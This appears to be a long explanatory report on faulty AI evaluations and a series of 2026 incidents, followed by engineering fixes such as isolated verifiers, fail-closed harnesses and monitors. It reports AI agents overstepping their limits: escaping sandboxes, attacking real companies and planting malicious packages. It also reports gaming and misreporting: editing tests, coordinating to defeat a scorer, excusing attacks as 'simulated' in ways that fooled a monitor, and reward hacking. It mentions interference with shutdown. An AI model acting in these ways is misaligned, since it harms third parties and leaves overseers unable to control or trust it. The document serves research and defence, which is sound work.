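An ambiguous goal causes a different problem by leaving it unclear which rule the model broke. If the library team tells an agent to "make all the tests pass" and the agent edits the tests, it may have ignored the team's wishes or followed the only instruction it had. A similar dispute arose in 2025 over tests in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. Critics thought the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first.

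Faults could also make a model look safer than it is. If a tool crashes before the model can do any harm, and the harness counts every harmless run as safe, a software failure will be mistaken for restraint. There seems to be no documented case of an evaluator scoring a crash or broken tool this way, though people probably look less hard for faults in runs that ended well. The mistake would be easy to make in a case like the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, where the attack on the real company ended when the company's server stopped responding. Someone who saw only a list of the model's actions couldn't tell that the server was the reason the model stopped.

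### Anthropic's two readings of its incidents

On July 30, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but acknowledged that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Claude's prompt said that Claude had no internet access, so it concluded, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that the real systems it found were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognized a real target.

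Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took back much of this. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now saw two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

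Anthropic based its new interpretation on several methods, including resampling experiments and a closer study of the models' written reasoning. In the resampling experiments, researchers cut a transcript short, edited what the model had just seen, and ran the model from there many times. If Claude had attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, better evidence that they were real should have made it stop.

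Signs that the internet was real mostly did not change what Claude Mythos 5 did. When these signs were added at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same share as without those signs. It stopped taking its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

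Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly stated that the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. The copies lacked the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet, so some of the gap may reflect trust in the prompt rather than bias.

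But the prompt can't explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although it had seen much more of the real internet.

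The model's own recent work also seems to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. Anthropic's view in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents therefore seems a bit optimistic, though a rule in the opening prompt might still work better than one that arrives in the middle of an attack.

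How often Claude Opus 4.7 engaged the company's system depended on permission. When asked, it identified the company as real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% of its answers to another question it described its access to the system as authorized. Adding evidence of a long-established business barely changed the rate of engagement (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, almost all of it read-only, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

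For Opus 4.7, the important fault was the missing rule about scope, since the false statement about the internet no longer misled it. The missing rule is a better excuse than Mythos 5 had, but only a partial one. When researchers asked who had authorized it to enter a real company's system, Opus 4.7 answered every time that it had no permission, but in reruns its reasoning raised the question without prompting only 1.5% of the time.

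### The model that stopped and the model that couldn't

In the third case, which looked like the most hopeful one in July, an internal research model backed away from a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original outcome may have been lucky, or the model may have a small chance of stopping at each step and so usually stop eventually. Anthropic doesn't know which explanation is right, and a single run could not have shown it.

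The harness was also faulty, because it set this model's target machine to run for only 24 hours. The machine shut down partway through the exercise, which left the model nothing in scope to attack. In another experiment, researchers reran the exercise from the moment the target disappeared and told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every rerun.

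In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that it couldn't finish, and used a command to abort the task. The command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system, collected credentials and read someone's personal information.

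Reporting only the break-in would make this model look more determined than it was. But the broken command doesn't fully explain its behavior, since a model that can't end a task can still stop attacking people. The model never questioned in its recorded reasoning whether it was authorized, and it raised the possibility that the target was unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of that reasoning.

### Excuses that convince a monitor

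Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic reviewed the Mythos 5 incident with one of its offline monitors, a language model that checks transcripts afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, Bercovich and colleagues had found that their monitor was worse at detecting ordinary reward hacking without the agent's commentary. The results probably differ because their agents often talked openly about cheating, while Mythos 5 gave reasons why its conduct was fine.

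Anthropic's second reading is more believable because it goes against the company's interest, but the evidence has weaknesses. Language models graded most of the reruns, and the reruns began partway through transcripts, when the model had already begun a course of action. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but the company considers the results inconclusive.

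The two readings also answer partly different questions. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is surely right. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also separates these questions, saying that environments must prevent harm however the model behaves and that the model's behavior needs its own investigation.

### AISI's edited summaries

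The AISI incident is a useful comparison because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain the model's conduct. Anthropic and AISI shared their findings and published separate analyses on October 23. Anthropic's was *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the worst run, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

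In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

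After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, since the model could state the facts when asked. But the edited summaries were odd because they described a plan of attack alongside reasons not to carry it out. In at least one run, Mythos 5 reasoned about this contradiction. A model that had read the same information at the start might have made a different plan.

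The mistakes in Mythos 5's reasoning also favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting this conclusion, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's.

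Six of the seven models in this comparison, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear for just three models, all from Anthropic.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven, but its good behavior is also hard to interpret. The researchers think part of the improvement may come from the model noticing that it might be in an alignment test, since models that notice this generally don't attack. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

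A model's guess about its surroundings can distort a propensity score in either direction. The model may attack more than it otherwise would if it thinks it is in a harmless simulation, and less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

### OpenAI's "outlier scenario"

OpenAI called its agents' conduct "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". By "outlier scenario" it meant a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents that led the models away from their goal. Jeffrey Ladish, of the AI safety organization Palisade Research, argued that the models knew their conduct was unwanted.

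The independent review by METR and Redwood Research supports Ladish on the main point. METR found that agents called any agent that had seen a worked-out flag "poisoned", because they thought the automatic scorer would disqualify it. They also recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. The agents would not have needed to disguise their method this way if they had thought it was allowed.

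The agents at least knew that the scorer would reject what they did. METR found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI likewise saw little sign of attempts to get past human reviewers. An agent can treat the scorer as an obstacle without thinking much about the people who set the task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, so the rule they broke was much clearer than the one in Opus 4.7's case.

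Ladish's argument is consistent with OpenAI's description, which already calls the behavior misaligned. But "outlier" is a weak description, because the problems that combined in the attack evidently weren't rare, even if the full combination may have been. OpenAI's investigation found accidentally impossible tasks in training two months before the attack. It also found agents improvising ways to communicate in training. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations are difficult to eliminate at the scale of its training.

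OpenAI has better support for its claim that its products would behave differently. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. The rate in a bare research setup is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among customers, but it is still relevant to research setups, where the attack happened.

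The reviewers could check only part of this. Their agreement covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, mostly from July 7 to 13, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR access to its transcripts.

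### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

A task that is impossible by accident is a fault, but an evaluator who knows that a task is impossible can use it to measure cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. A program that follows the description must fail, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating.

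Researchers altered one expected result in some SWE-bench tasks and made two tests contradict each other in others, so that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the first group and 54% of the second. More capable models generally cheated more. The wording of the prompt strongly affected how much models cheated, and GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag the problem and stop.

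The design shows whether the agent departed from the description, but not why. When only one test's expected result is altered, an agent might decide in good faith that the test is right and the description is out of date, as a programmer sometimes would. That explanation is less plausible when two tests contradict each other, because no sensible program can pass both. This may explain some of the difference between 76% and 54%. Either way, the evaluator can describe a pass as defiance only after saying plainly that the description takes priority.

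Anthropic's follow-up assessment applied the same idea to newer models and more serious misconduct. A language model acting as an auditor simulated the environment, and the tasks had no legitimate solution. In one scenario, the agent could capture the flag only by going outside the stated scope. In another, it could complete a coding task only by crossing its sandbox boundary. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with the hacking made easy to test willingness more than skill.

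| What the researchers counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious package and breaking into a third party's system. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic is wary of the absolute rates because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with doubtful permissions come up in real use.

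If a model attacks after correctly working out that nobody can get hurt, the attack doesn't show that it would attack a real person. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, Mythos 5 correctly wrote that something about the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. Messages from the supposed humans may reveal the simulation, since a language model writes them.

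Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, but they can still mislead. Anthropic hesitates to give a precise ranking of its models because the order depends on how the auditor works. It says that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every replication, but in its own results for the sandbox scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate, at 70%.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows the situation is simulated. They point out that some models also say this in real use, and Mythos 5 said it while attacking real people. The recommendation seems right, provided the evidence isn't treated as conclusive. A model that permits itself anything in a simulation could act the same way in real use if it mistakes real use for a simulation, and Mythos 5 was poor at telling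 the two apart.

UK AISI has applied this approach to models before their release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards, as it did for Zero Energy.

### What a rewarded bug teaches

Similar faults in training, rather than in the tests, can change the model itself. A later evaluation may then accurately measure a bad disposition that those faults produced.

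OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, using an interface that offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gained administrator rights and used them to change the time. In another task, it had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but a flaw let it access and copy the hidden program. Both runs earned a positive reward, so training made similar behavior more likely.

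OpenAI's review of the models' reasoning found that such out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. These changes are consistent with training having taught the model to look for ways around broken tools, but they don't prove it, because OpenAI didn't report training a comparison model without the flawed tasks.

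MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a model about reward hacks and then trained it in real coding environments vulnerable to those hacks. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests and, in 12% of runs of one test, tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking.

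When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. That misconduct apparently depends on whether the model learns that an exploit is permitted or that it is forbidden but rewarded. An unclear rule in a training task can therefore worsen the model's behavior outside that task.

Anthropic found a similar effect in its Hugging Face simulation. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

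The origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning is less clear. Anthropic found milder forms in about 2% to 4% of its models' training episodes, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes came from certain computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution because of a flaw. The environments were in fact simulated, so training may have left the model too ready to assume that other environments are too.

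Anthropic had also built training environments to teach the opposite lesson. In these, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get around it. The company left them out of Mythos 5's final training because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy and employees found the version without them more usable. That version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, which may have affected the employees' preference.

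Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider set of these environments. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

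## Which engineering practices make evaluations harder to exploit?

Evaluators can seldom retrain the model they are testing, so they mostly have to fix the test, and the right fix depends on the fault. For example, locking away the test files keeps an agent from editing them, but a team whose tests check too little also has to write more careful ones.

### Six isolation measures, one at a time

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much exploitation each of six common isolation measures would prevent by itself. For each of the 419 exploit episodes in their corpus, they checked whether each measure would have made the agent's route impossible. The episodes came from 178 task packages (a task's files and settings). The researchers counted a measure as fixing a package on one of their conditions only if it would have stopped every episode in that package that broke the condition.

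| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed packages it fixed |
|---|---|
| A separate environment for the verifier | 82–95% on I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the verifier's files until grading | Most of the separate verifier's gain on I1 |
| An agent account without administrator rights | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Read-only task files | A third on I2 |
| Restricted system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Blocked outbound network access | 2% |

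With a separate verifier, the harness copies the requested work into an environment that the agent has never touched and grades it there. This protects the secrecy of the answers (I1), control of the verifier (I2), the handoff (I3) and the source of the score (I4). None of the other five measures fixed I3 or I4 in any package.

Measures that take less work achieve some of the same gain. Hiding the verifier's files until grading begins does nearly as much for I1, so most of the leaked material must have been in the agent's environment. Making the task files read-only helps less, because agents could also tamper with the software the tests depend on, write through a running service, or include the tampering in the submission itself.

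These figures show how many known routes each measure would have closed, but an agent whose route was closed might have looked for another.

No measure helped with failure handling (I5) or semantic adequacy (I7). A verifier that treats a crash as a pass will still do so on its own machine, and running the library's three late-fee tests in a clean container does not make them more thorough.

A separate verifier also leaves some gaps in the first four conditions. An office assistant may have to search the mailbox that holds the protected messages. The annotators also repeatedly found verifiers that opened the agent's file in a format that can contain executable code. Separation limits what such code can reach, but the code can still run during grading. To address this, the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack, calls for reading the agent's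 output only as data and checking it against an expected format.

### Why network access mattered so little, and then so much

Zheng and colleagues explain that the 2% for blocking the network, which looks odd after the incidents of summer 2026, is low because the exploits in their corpus were local. The tests, answer files and score files that agents targeted were mostly on the machine where they were working, and cutting the internet connection doesn't protect those files. The telecom run, in which an agent downloaded the answers, was unusual.

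Restricting web access can matter a good deal when benchmark answers are online. NIST cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up answers and found that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

The corpus counts routes to a false score and weights every package equally, but the summer's incidents damaged outside organizations, and one open connection was enough to cause that damage. A measure that closes only 2% of the routes to a false score may still be the one that keeps an agent out of an outside organization's database. Similarly, restricting system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) and related privileges fixed only two packages, but in both the agent could access the controls of its own container.

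OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access when they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, two of them gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on July 9. The company's network controls blocked the second agent's first attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service.

OpenAI has since removed that service from the research environment where these agents ran. It now bars high-risk workloads from connecting to the internet, directly or through another system, except through a cached service that specific tasks may use. It enforces these limits both at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster, so that a single flaw shouldn't bypass both.

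In late 2025, CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline and to let agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit approved domains. It had found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and in security exercises also to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers. The policy is a sensible compromise for preventing agents from looking up answers. But OpenAI's package service existed for the same purpose, so restricting agents to approved connections is unsafe if any of the approved services are unsafe.

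### Patching a benchmark and attacking it again

Blocking the exploits an agent already uses is easier than predicting how it will respond to the repair. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent BenchJack's working exploits and list of flaws, then having the agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working.

BenchJack then ran a new audit of the patched versions. Only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

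The researchers attribute the difference to the original designs. The benchmarks that held up kept agents well isolated, scored work by fixed rules, and read results in a structured form. In weaker designs, such as those where the agent and verifier share a process, a patch can block one method of tampering but leave many others available. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs to patch.

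The four benchmarks that had responded well (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) then went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of exploitable tasks fell with each round, ending at zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

That zero means BenchJack could find no more exploits. The same auditor found the flaws and measured the repair, and both it and the patching agent ran on Claude Code, so they may well have missed the same problems. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, BenchJack had missed many of the exploits that agents actually used. Using a different attacker would have tested the repair better.

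The choice of benchmarks also biases the result in favor of patching. Wang and colleagues say that repeated patching works on benchmarks "without fatal design flaws", but they picked these four because the first patches had worked. Their own summary lists isolation failure among the major flaws of one of the four, SWE-bench Pro. Its design may have been less bad than that label suggests, or it may be impossible to tell which flaws are fatal before trying to patch them.

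A low exploit rate doesn't show that a benchmark still works, because a verifier that rejected every submission, even correct ones, would have an exploit rate of zero.

### Checking what counts as success

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist from Zhu and colleagues recommends an automatic solver that completes each task by the intended route. If the solver fails, the task, the environment or the verifier has a fault. Rerunning the solver periodically would also have shown when website changes broke 13 of OSWorld's browser tasks.

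In their checklist, Wang and colleagues ask designers to run a do-nothing agent on every task and treat any score above zero as a gap in the scoring. This check would have exposed the 19 airline tasks in τ-bench that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. If refusing is the right answer, the verifier needs some evidence of a refusal beyond an unchanged database.

Both checks are easy to run, but they miss many faults. The unfair pylint test in SWE-bench Verified would pass both, because the human fix contains the function name that the test requires and an empty submission doesn't. The weak seaborn test would also pass both. To find such faults, someone must try submissions that are correct in an unexpected way and submissions that are almost correct.

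In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask designers to review tests by hand and to measure their quality, for instance by how much of the program they run. This measure is limited because a test can run a line of code without checking what it does. For tasks graded by their end state, the checklist calls for a reference that includes every end state a correct agent could produce. The verifier should also check parts of the environment that the task shouldn't affect. Otherwise, an agent could change the right booking, delete three others and still pass.

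Evaluations that grade text answers need their own checks. Zhu and colleagues found that problems with string matching had inflated performance on WebArena by 5.2%. They suggest choosing questions that an agent can't pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. If a model judges the answers, they recommend a trial to test whether its verdicts are consistent and match people's. Wang and colleagues add that the judge's prompt should clearly mark where the agent's text begins and ends, and that fixed rules should check the judge's scores where possible.

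CAISI suggests held-out tests that check different values from those the agent can see. In the thin version of the library task, testing a few unseen loans would catch the hard-coded fees. But hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified have also rejected correct work because they enforced details that the instructions never mentioned. Hidden tests should therefore use different examples without adding requirements.

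Reviewing takes a lot of skilled time. Experts did about 5,100 reviews to screen candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI later found serious faults in more than half of the problems it audited. Careful reviewers evidently miss a lot when they read tests without seeing how capable agents fail them.

Pilot runs can show where to look for bugs. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking outliers. If agents consistently fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were outliers of the first kind.

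Since its incidents, Anthropic has asked partners who run cyber evaluations on its unreleased models to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. This is easy when someone has written a solution, but some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution to run. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest valid ones, which are the ones that could reveal a new ability. A reasonable compromise would be to run unproven tasks separately, with closer supervision and a working way to give up. The model in Anthropic's reruns always took that option.

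### Saying what is allowed

CAISI reviewed its own transcripts and found that some of its prompts had been too loose and others too strict. On Cybench, it had never told models not to look up published solutions. On CVE-Bench, it had told them to use only the information provided, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable, as human researchers often do this.

The new CVE-Bench prompt puts each rule in a labeled block. Agents may download and inspect the source code but may not look up analyses of the weakness or code that exploits it. The prompt also requires them to cause the specified effect through the described weakness, and states that they will fail if they use another method, such as overloading the server. This requirement addresses the loophole behind CAISI's highest rate of successful cheating.

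CAISI's principle is to state all the rules the evaluators mean to enforce, and only those. If a rule is missing or vague, the score partly measures how each model fills the gap. A rule that is too strict may forbid methods the model would use in real work and make the model look less capable than it is. CAISI also keeps hints out of the rule blocks so that agents don't mistake advice for a limit.

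An unenforced rule can make a comparison worse, because models that obey it lose to models that break it. If only a few runs break the rule, CAISI suggests discarding them. If many do, a judging model can check every run and mark the violations as failures. This fixes the weak goal directly by making the method part of the success criterion, but the evaluation then relies on another judge.

Anthropic asks its partners to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits in every prompt, and to write them as instructions rather than claims about the environment. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" is false.

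Limits written in the prompt reduce misconduct but don't prevent it. Claude Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder of its scope after only three more turns of work, so these limits can't replace closing a connection the agent isn't supposed to use.

### Checking the sandbox before a run

At Irregular, the prompt was false because neither company had checked the internet connection. Anthropic acknowledged in July that carefully validating every path to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's guidelines for partners now require this check before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the credentials for that service must stay outside the sandbox.

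The guidelines also call for partners to have the model under test attack the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This is risky with a capable model, but it is better to find out that the model can escape under these conditions than during an unattended run.

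Anthropic wants partners to test for escapes at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose a flaw lets an agent escape in one run out of a thousand. Twenty trial attempts would have only about a 2% chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have over a 99% chance of at least one escape.

An environment that passes a check can become exploitable later. OpenAI notes that several apparently unrelated changes over a few days can combine to open a gap, so it is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release, which helps for a small test but isn't practical for a company's whole research network.

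### What to do when something crashes

A harness that fails closed never records a pass when a program crashes or a service goes down, which can happen however well a team prepares. Failing closed fixes I5, which no isolation measure could fix, and it often takes only a few lines of code. For example, Terminal-Bench required every reported test to pass, but it should also have required at least one test to be reported.

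Dropping crashed runs from the total can inflate an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and crashes on 20. Leaving out the crashes raises its score from 50% to 62.5%, and an agent that could crash the harness whenever it was stuck would raise its score further. In their checklist, Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers not to silently drop failed or crashed tasks from the total.

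Counting a crash as the agent's failure is unfair if the harness caused it. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting interruptions in outside services, stopping the evaluation and telling its users. BenchShield has a separate verdict for runs with missing or contradictory evidence. It is probably safest to report crashes separately and rerun those that the agent demonstrably didn't cause.

A safety evaluation that fails closed does not record a crash as good behavior. If a run breaks before the agent has had a chance to misbehave, it should not count as evidence either way.

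### Watching runs and reading the logs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added monitors that can interrupt a run. Anthropic's monitors check for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. They block the action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. In tests, they reliably caught the behavior from Anthropic's earlier incidents, though Anthropic had built them knowing what had gone wrong.

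*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

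That last rule may matter more than the detectors. It would have required the staff who found the message board on June 27 to have a reason to let the run continue. An hour in total would also have limited the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents extended their access over several days. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Reading logs afterward is slower but can reveal problems nobody thought to monitor for. CAISI advises starting with "overzealous" reviewing models that flag too much, then refining their instructions as people check the results. CAISI uses cases where the models disagree to find unclear rules, and keeps the human verdicts for testing later versions.

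A search of transcripts can easily miss something. Anthropic's first scan left out a set of transcripts that had also had internet access, and the company noticed them only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet use, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

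A detailed audit of each run costs much more. Zheng and colleagues put the full BenchShield analysis at $5 to $10 per run, so auditing as many runs as Anthropic's first scan covered would cost roughly $700,000 to $1.4 million. The structural part takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, so an evaluator could apply it to every run and use the rest of the analysis only on doubtful cases. The evaluator would first have to convert existing benchmarks to the format BenchShield supports.

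People still have to judge the results, and they make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

### Telling others about known flaws

CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which setup to use. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend that benchmarks set standard expectations about what agents can use and what they may not do.

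Published transcripts also helped outsiders work out how far copying from the code's history had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of transcripts if the rest must stay private, or at least describing the setup and how the evaluator looked for cheating. Zhu and colleagues include reporting in their checklist because some flaws are impractical to fix, and readers can allow for them only if the benchmark's developers disclose them.

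Publishing solutions is risky because they can end up in a model's training data or be found by an agent with internet access. CAISI's response is to consider sharing them only on request. Descriptions of the grading can also help agents cheat, and the ExploitGym paper did this by revealing which check to expect. Still, hiding a known flaw seems worse, since agents may find it anyway and users will keep trusting the scores.

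### Pauses, computing power and lost realism

The laboratories' repairs delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many workloads involving its Astra models were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

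Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations while it put the new measures in place and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In April, well before it knew of the incidents, it had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month because new environments were arriving faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings.

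Pausing evaluations also delays finding out what a new model can do. OpenAI is moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which should limit the damage.

The loss of realism is harder to measure. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do in an attacker's hands. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason, and some used it to act against people outside the exercise. Anthropic allows exceptions to its offline rule, but for unreleased models it first wants to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. If they can't, the evaluator may have to test offline and report the score as a low estimate.
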